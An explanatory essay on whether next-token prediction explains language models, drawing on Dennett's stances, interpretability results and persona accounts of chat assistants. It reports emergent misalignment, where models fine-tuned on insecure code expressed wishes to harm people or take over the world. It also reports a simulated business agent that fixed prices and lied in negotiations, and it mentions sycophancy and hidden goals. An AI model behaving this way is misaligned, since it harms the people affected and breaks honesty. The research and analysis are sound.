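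Grzankowski and colleagues offer a vague alternative. They describe language models as next-token predictors "and token network mapping devices", meaning that the models learn associations among many tokens. They contrast this with a system that predicts each token from the previous one alone. But next-token training has always used all the earlier text that fits in the context, so a defender of the reductive view would accept their description. Their reply would be stronger if they named a particular structure and showed what it does, as researchers did in the Othello-GPT experiments.

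A more sophisticated form of reductionism has the same weakness. The economist Brad DeLong wrote *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) in response to an enthusiastic account of how Claude plans rhymes. He argues that words such as "reasoning" and "planning" are not useful for these models even as metaphors. He thinks we learn more by treating trained networks as "extremely flexible interpolation functions". In the title, he compares them to kernel smoothers, which estimate the value at a new point by averaging known values nearby, weighting the closest most heavily.

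Interpolation depends on which texts the network treats as close to each other. Two lists of Othello moves may share few moves in the same order and still lead to the same board. If a network gives them the same continuations, it must treat them as close, and we can explain why only by finding out what it represents. Interpolation may correctly describe such a network, but most of the explanation is in the measure of distance, which the network had to learn.

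### A job or a species?

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, responded to readers who had objected to Piper's article. Where she had stressed the later stages of training, he argued that even the stage of pure prediction tells us little about what goes on inside the model. He compared humans and AI systems at four levels:

| Level | Humans | AI systems |
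|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learning method | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| What the learner practises | Predicting what the senses will receive next | Predicting the next token |
| What this practice builds | Models of the world and methods such as arithmetic | The same, according to Alexander |
| How the system encodes it | Patterns of activity in neurons | Geometric patterns in activations |

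Evolution favoured people who had children, but someone solving a math problem isn't thinking about having children. Alexander argues that training a model to predict tokens similarly shapes it, but the model doesn't necessarily answer a math question by recalling which word fragments often occur together.

His example comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Claude represents this count along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities by what amounts to rotating such curves. A separate feature for each possible count might take 100 dimensions. A single number that rises with the count would need only one, but the network can't distinguish its values finely enough. Claude has had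 further training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, although it is hard to see why later training would reward predicting line breaks.

Alexander himself points out a flaw in the comparison with evolution. Evolution belongs on the same level as the companies, while next-token prediction belongs on the level of what a brain learns during life. A forum post, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, raises a related doubt about such analogies. Humans are born with very few goals and learn most of them from feedback, so even within one lifetime we need to distinguish what training rewards from what a learner pursues. Evolution also acts on genes, and people learn most of what they know later, whereas gradient descent sets a model's weights directly. The gap between training and result could therefore be smaller for a language model than for a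 human.

Alexander's closer comparison, between predicting tokens and predicting sensations, relies on a theory of the brain called predictive coding. He says his account of how predictive coding teaches us arithmetic is oversimplified. Sam, who writes the newsletter *Apperceptive*, sees real similarities between language models and parts of the brain, but attributes much of the models' puzzling behaviour to the parts of human cognition they lack. If that is right, we can't infer from similar learning methods that the minds they produce are similar.

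The argument about the mechanism doesn't have to rely on brains, though. One unexpected mechanism in a trained network is enough to show that an objective doesn't determine a mechanism, and the curves for line breaks are one. I disagree mainly with Alexander's next step, where he writes that the processes built by prediction look like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs. The line-break result shows that Claude uses something more elaborate than a table of token frequencies, but doesn't show that it resembles human thought. And when GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" because "own" was the more likely word, its training objective clearly affected how it did the task.

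### Why a loss is not a goal

"It only predicts the next token" can also suggest that the model is trying to predict. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against a similar inference about reinforcement learning. He called a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Someone who wants pizza, for example, isn't a reward optimizer just because eating pizza triggers reward in the brain.

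Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button strengthens whatever computations led to this behaviour, and those may be about trash and cans, not about the button. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, that alone gives it no reason to press the button. Training can select for high reward without producing a system that seeks reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness, but people mainly pursue other things. And if the robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

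Turner adds briefly that a similar lesson applies to loss signals. Training on Othello games selects for low loss, and therefore for tracking the board, which lowers the loss. Neither fact implies that the network has a goal. Next-token training also doesn't directly reward a base model for steering events towards low loss, because under teacher forcing the model's predictions never affect what it has to predict later. For example, gradient descent can't reward the model for writing dull, repetitive text to make its later predictions easier.

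A later note in Turner's essay limits his conclusion about reinforcement learning to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He wrote that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. According to another forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. To find out what a particular system pursues, we would have to test it in situations where getting reward and doing the task require different actions.

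### Do lower-level explanations compete with higher ones?

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, examines the general form of the reductive argument. If we can fully describe a model's operations as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction, the argument runs, psychological descriptions are redundant. He replies with three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. Take the human sense of temperature:

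- At the computational level, its purpose is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold.
- At the algorithmic level, it compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors.
- At the implementational level, nerves carry those signals from the skin to the brain.

These descriptions complement one another, and none of them rules out that someone feels cold. For a language model, Shevlin places next-token prediction at the computational level and matrix multiplication at the algorithmic level. He thinks these two descriptions have little bearing on whether a psychological description also applies. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a fallacy to deny that a model has some cognitive capacity merely because we can describe its operations in less abstract terms. It recommends experiments on the behaviour and inner workings of trained models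 instead.

But a psychological description can be compatible with next-token prediction without being correct or useful. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that training on next-token prediction fits both the hypothesis that a model matches superficial patterns and the opposite hypothesis, that it has a general ability to work out what people think. We can't tell from the training objective which is right.

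Shevlin does think the details of the mechanism sometimes matter. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many can accurately judge whether two objects are the same shape seen from different angles. We say they do the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, so "mental imagery" refers to a way of doing such tasks as well as to success in them. He calls concepts like this "deep" and considers nausea another example. He regards belief and desire as "shallow" because we ascribe them without much regard to the mechanism.

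He also identifies a debunking argument. Suppose a chatbot says that it feels happy. Its training text contains many examples of people saying so, and developers then trained it to talk like a person. This history explains the sentence, so we don't need to suppose that the chatbot is happy. Appealing to Marr's levels doesn't rebut this argument, because the competing explanation is about how the model came to speak this way, not about another level of the same system. Shevlin doubts that the argument works equally well against humans, who learn their concepts by interacting with the world and other people. This is a problem for Alexander's claim that humans and AIs are on a par at every level.

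But some explanations from training are compatible with an account of the finished model. Training on games explains why Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, partly by explaining why the network came to represent the board. The chatbot's training, by contrast, explains the words "I'm happy" without any step that involves happiness. An explanation from training therefore makes an internal state redundant only if it can account for the behaviour without relying on that state. Whether it can is often an empirical question about the network.

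### The best case for the reductive view

Reductive explanations deserve more credit than some critics give them, because they can predict what a model will do. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict that GPT-4 would do worse at reversing a list of words when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. *Deflating Deflationism* objects that people apply reductive explanations in retrospect, to argue that something a model has already done doesn't call for a psychological explanation. That is a fair criticism of many uses of "it only predicts the next token", but it doesn't apply to McCoy and colleagues' work.

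No other common description of these models led anyone to expect this. If we think of GPT-4 as a helpful assistant that knows how to reverse a list, we would expect the words on the list to hardly matter. Piper advises readers to predict what Claude will do by asking what a very smart, motivated person would do. That works for many requests, but it would not have suggested that GPT-4 could decode a cipher with a shift of three and fail with a shift of two. So if we reject "it only predicts the next token" entirely, we lose a description that helps us anticipate such failures.

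None of this supports the word "only", because the training objective predicted the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how well a particular network can carry out the task. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare ciphers that GPT-4 couldn't, and the objective doesn't explain why.

### Explaining the model and explaining its parts

The training objective explains why a model would learn to predict line breaks. Many documents have lines of a fixed width, so predicting where they break lowers the loss. We could have worked this out without looking inside the model, but it doesn't tell us whether the model counts characters, counts words or relies on punctuation. These methods would agree on ordinary prose but could give different answers for a line that consists of one very long word.

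To predict what happens there, we need to know what the parts of the network do. If one part records the number of characters so far and another compares it with the line width, we should expect the model to handle the long word. We should also expect that changing the recorded number would move the predicted line break. This explains the model's behavior by what each part contributes to the rest, without referring to what Claude believes or wants, so it is still a design-stance explanation.

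An engineer can reject "it only predicts the next token" and still describe the network entirely in terms of functions. She first has to discover those functions by experiment, which nobody has yet done for most of what a large language model does. Both sides of the argument tend to miss this option. Defenders of the reductive view treat any talk of learned structure as a step towards crediting the model with a mind, and so do some of their critics.

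## When does it help to ascribe beliefs and goals to a model?

People who use language models rarely have functional explanations to rely on, so they predict what the assistant will do from what they think it knows and is trying to do. Dennett accepted predictions of this kind for chess computers because they worked. It is less clear when they work for language models. It is also unclear whether the beliefs and goals would belong to the network or to a character in the text it produces.

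### Dennett's test

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The grid can be predicted by applying the rule to every cell at every step. But some groups of cells, called gliders, drift across the grid and keep returning to the same shape. Someone who notices a glider can predict where it will be a hundred steps later with hardly any calculation, though the prediction fails if the glider hits something. Dennett regards beliefs and desires as patterns of this sort in what people do. On this view, ascribing them to a system is worthwhile only if it predicts behaviour that simpler descriptions miss.

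A description can be useful without being true, so a critic can accept that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system and still deny that the system has them. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that an alien able to calculate every physical cause would not need to ascribe beliefs to anyone. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, an article on Dennett's realism, explains his reply that such an alien would miss something real. In Dennett's example, a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The alien could calculate the same outcome, but it would not understand how a person could predict it from so little information.

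Philosophers disagree about how realist this view is. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how committed Dennett is to realism and proposes a stricter standard, which requires that a short program be able to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. A linear probe that reads the board from Othello-GPT's activations is roughly such a program.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two hypotheses. A "device" maps its inputs directly to outputs by some rule. An "agent" has a goal and usually chooses the best action for reaching it. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals, so the observer averages over them, giving each a prior probability. If the observer considers devices and agents equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

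P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed behaviour for agents, and D is the average for devices.

Suppose a robot on a grid makes ten moves, all east, towards a particular square. If the only device we consider moves at random in four directions, D is 4⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00000095. Suppose an agent makes the best move 90% of the time, and we give the goal of reaching that square a 1% prior. Leaving other goals aside, A is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035. The agent hypothesis is then about 3,700 times as probable as the device hypothesis.

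But random movement is a weak alternative to the agent hypothesis. Another device might start in a random direction and then repeat its last move 90% of the time, which would produce these ten moves with a probability of 0.25 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.097. If we assign this rule 1% of the device hypothesis's probability, the agent's lead shrinks from 3,700:1 to less than 4:1. If we assign it 10%, the device leads by nearly 3:1.

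An obstacle could reverse the result again, for example if walls left only one shortest route to the square, with two turns among its ten moves. The agent would be as likely as before to follow it. The device that repeats its last move would have only a 3.3% chance of making each turn, so the agent would be ahead by about 250 to 1, even with the 10% share. This resembles Dennett's point about the phone call, because we can predict the outcome from the goal even when circumstances change the steps.

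Orseau and colleagues ran such comparisons on a simulated triangle that could move towards any of four coloured balloons. They compared the hypothesis that the triangle was a device, which chose each move from its last move and the square in front of it, with the hypothesis that it was an agent heading for a balloon. The table gives −ln of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the triangle's path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

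| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The third row shows that an agent can be inefficient and still look like an agent. In the fifth row, the agent hypothesis allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance, it scored 92.1, and the device hypothesis would have scored better. The result depends on which agents the observer considers, as well as which devices.

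The test concerns the best description of a system's behaviour, not whether the system plans internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network simply maps positions to moves. Describing that mapping in full takes a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. But they set aside Dennett's design stance, which for a language model supplies the main alternatives to beliefs and goals: the explanation from the objective and whatever functional explanations researchers have found.

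### Can any behaviour look like an agent's?

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) present a theorem that poses a problem for this approach. For any deterministic system, there is some combination of beliefs and a goal that makes its behaviour the only optimal choice. We can always say the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible, so even a falling stone can be interpreted as rational. In the mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say their work calls into question whether an observer can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues proposed.

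The theorem allows any goal, however contrived, but a Bayesian comparison gives contrived goals low prior probabilities. If we treat "make exactly this sequence" as one of 4¹⁰ equally likely goals, one for each possible sequence of ten moves, its prior is 4⁻¹⁰. Even if the robot pursued it perfectly, that goal would explain its path no better than random movement. The goal of reaching a square explains the path better because one short description covers all ten moves. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which ascriptions are better, and they doubt that the trivial ones would ever be useful.

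The theorem still matters because it shows how much depends on the priors. Bayes' rule is also harder to apply when both the beliefs and the goal are unknown. Orseau and colleagues gave their agent an accurate map, so they had to infer only its goal. A false answer from a language model could mean that the model is mistaken, that it wants to deceive us, or that it is writing the lines of a mistaken character.

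### What base models believe and want

Saying that a base model wants to predict well adds nothing to saying that training made it accurate. Both claims assign the same probability to every output, so no output can favour one over the other in the Bayesian comparison.

Ascribing the goal of low loss to a model would be useful if the model took extra steps to achieve it, such as making its own text repetitive. Base models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, but mechanisms that copy earlier text, such as induction heads, could produce these loops without that goal.

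Beliefs are more useful, because they can summarize what a model has worked out from its prompt. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment on BART and T5, which were trained to restore missing text rather than to predict the next token. The models read descriptions of laboratory procedures, and researchers then edited their representation of a beaker so that it showed the beaker as full or empty. After an edit to "empty", the models never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. We can correctly predict this, and many other things a model might write, by saying that it now believes the beaker is empty. The functional explanation, that later computations use a record of the beaker's state, is more precise, but it requires finding that record first.

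The beliefs we ascribe to a model may apply only to the text it is continuing. A good base model will continue an astronomy textbook as if the Earth is round, and a flat-Earth pamphlet as if it is flat. If we ascribe either belief to the network as a whole, we will be wrong about how it continues one of the two texts.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Andreas proposes that the beliefs belong to the writer whom the model infers from the text. He imagines an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, so to predict the rest of an article, a model has to infer which kind of author wrote the beginning.

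Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles only to predict the next token, without author labels. A linear probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token of a new article. He then started the network from the average state for articles by the first kind of author, and 89% of its output fitted that author's beliefs. The network had no consistent view across articles, so he concludes that it is not itself an agent with something to communicate, although it can act like one in a given context.

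Experiments with real text support part of this. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting its value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas also describes results from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people online often answer wrongly. Language models gave true answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the test, so they changed only the kind of answer the models produced.

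The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes a similar distinction between a simulator and the "simulacra" it generates. The simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern how people and rocks move but don't have anyone's aims. A base model can generate a character who wants to rob a bank and a guard who wants to stop him, sometimes in the same scene. The network doesn't have the robber's goal, since it would just as readily continue a story in which he is caught. Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis is that a system trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals. A better predictor can also still simulate foolish characters, because accurate prediction sometimes requires them.

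A character in generated text can also be less definite than a person. *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 paper by Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chat assistant may say that it has thought of an object and then answer questions about it. If the user regenerates the final turn, where the assistant reveals the object, it may name a different one that fits all the same answers. We would be wrong to predict its answers by ascribing to it a belief about which object it had chosen, because it need not have chosen one. The theory of belief states leads us to expect this, since the text so far is compatible with several continuations.

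### The assistant as a character

In chat assistants, further training makes one character far more likely than the others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that this explains much of what assistants do. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. In their account, a network learns to simulate many characters during next-token training, and further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel. This takes the design stance towards the network and the intentional stance towards the character.

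One piece of evidence is that assistants describe themselves in ways that suit human characters. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Fictional machines seem to influence assistants too. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that further training rewarded this goal, but it often appears in stories about dangerous AI.

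Marks and colleagues also cite a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The corresponding base models already have this direction, which seems to represent helpful, professional people. That fits the claim that further training selects one of the characters the network can already simulate. But a small share of the features researchers find in further-trained models have no counterpart in the base model.

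### Emergent misalignment

A harder test is whether the character explains why training on one kind of behaviour changes another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The models then became harmful in unrelated conversations, and some expressed a desire to hurt people or take over the world, a result the researchers named emergent misalignment. The training rewarded only insecure code, which gives no obvious reason to expect harmful behaviour elsewhere.

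Marks and colleagues explain the effect of training on insecure code by asking what sort of character would provide it. Suppose the network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and a 99% probability that it is competent and well-meaning. A malicious Assistant would write insecure code half the time, and a competent, well-meaning one would do so 1% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of malice is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. A malicious character would also give harmful advice on other subjects.

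This way of thinking suggests a remedy, known as inoculation prompting, which is to have the user ask for insecure code in the training examples. A well-meaning character might write insecure code when asked, so the examples are no longer evidence of malice. Models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The code was the same, so the difference must come from the context in which the model learned to write it. This result is better evidence for this way of thinking than the original result, which researchers explained only after it surprised them.

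Marks and colleagues report that other researchers looked inside versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned and found a "toxic persona" feature whose strength controlled the harmful behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This is a functional explanation of one part of the model, but because the part's function involves a type of character, it supports the intentional explanation instead of competing with it.

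But describing gradient descent as updating on evidence about a character is only an approximation. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to describe all further training this way, because training can also build new mechanisms.

### Does the character explain everything?

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what else might have goals. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network has no goals, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. On an intermediate view, further training builds a simple "router" that chooses characters in a way that serves an aim none of them has. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might switch to whichever character seems most engaging.

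People sometimes attribute the shoggoth view to janus. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* disputes this, quoting janus, who was looking for a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

An experiment with an imaginary coin shows that the Assistant's preferences can influence text outside its own turns. The prompt was a user message that offered a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails, and it stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, the model generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

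A model that only predicted user messages should have no such preference about how a fair coin lands, so further training had changed more than the Assistant's replies. The result doesn't show whether the network itself has goals that match the Assistant's or whether the Assistant's traits also affect other text the network writes.

The router view also makes it harder to ascribe beliefs to a model. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The answers might be identical, but only Alice would be lying. To tell which the network learned, researchers would have to look inside it or find questions that a lying Alice and an ignorant Bob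 would answer differently.

### Measuring the pursuit of goals

Ascribing goals is more useful for explaining further-trained systems than base models, especially when the system acts over many steps. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. These actions are not very surprising if we ascribe to it the goal of maximizing profit, but we would not have expected them if we had thought of it as an honest, helpful writer.

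*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, offers a scale for such comparisons. It scores a system by how much better we can predict its actions if we assume that they tend to serve a given goal than if we assume that they are random. On the grid, a random move has 2 bits of uncertainty, because there are four equally likely directions. If a robot makes the best move 90% of the time, knowing its goal reduces the uncertainty to about 0.6 bits, so it scores about 1.4 bits per move. A robot that always makes the best move would score 2 bits, and one that ignores the goal would score zero. Because the comparison is with random action, a simple device can also score highly, as the robot that repeats its last move shows.

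*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully chat models use their abilities to pursue a goal given in the prompt. It tests a model's skill at the parts of a task, uses the results to estimate how well the model should do on the whole task, and compares that estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models did worse than their skills allowed, and prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. A model that can do every step may therefore still stop early or gather too little information, so someone who assumed it strongly wanted to succeed would overestimate how well it would do.

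Both studies measure how a model pursues a goal that the researchers specify. They don't show whether a model has goals of its own that persist from one conversation to the next. The coin experiment bears more directly on that question, but it concerns a preference between two tasks, not a plan.

### Do models have beliefs?

Eleni Angelou, in a forum essay on language models and Dennett's stances, argues that the intentional stance is indispensable in practice for chat models. Nobody can work out a good prompt by thinking about the graphics cards a model runs on, and knowing that the model was trained hardly helps either. Researchers already describe models as knowing and reasoning, and she thinks this is justified because most of GPT-4's output is indistinguishable from a person's. In a later post she limits the claim to a single conversation and combines the stances. When a model flatters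 a user, for example, we can say both that it has inferred what the user wants to hear and that preference training rewarded agreement.

Angelou's case is convincing for ordinary requests, where it usually helps to explain what we want as we would to a colleague. But Dennett's test is whether ascribing beliefs and goals helps us predict behavior, not whether the output sounds human. GPT-4 wrote fluent English even when it decoded ciphers wrongly, and McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict which messages would be hardest. Angelou also writes that a language model's broad goal is to model text, much as the goal of humans is reproduction. The comparison undermines her claim, since people mostly pursue other things.

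Philosophers who ask whether models really have beliefs often separate representing the world from acting on it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein cite research on models' internal states to argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Beliefs and desires would also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence on whether models have these inconclusive. Shanahan was more sceptical in 2022, arguing that a bare language model doesn't have beliefs in the full sense because it can't check what it says against the world and correct it. That objection has less force for an assistant that can run code or search the web.

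Coherence is another common requirement, and models often fail to meet it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two conflicting versions of the Assistant, one who says "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who knows the answer. They compare it to an actor with contradictory stage directions.

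This may be right, but if we count human-like behaviour as evidence for the character account and attribute every strange mistake to the network's limitations, nothing can count against the account. Attributing mistakes to the network is legitimate when we can say in advance which ones to expect. For example, because the network reads text as tokens rather than individual letters, we can expect it to have trouble counting letters, whatever character it is simulating.

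The reversal curse is a case where ascribing a belief predicts too much. If we say that GPT-4 believes Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, we would expect it to name either one when given the other, but it could name only Pfeiffer. People sometimes fail in similar ways, recognizing a fact in one form but not in another. For GPT-4, the order of the names in the training text predicts its answers better than the belief does. Ascribing the belief is more useful when the prompt itself states the relationship, since it then usually predicts both answers correctly.
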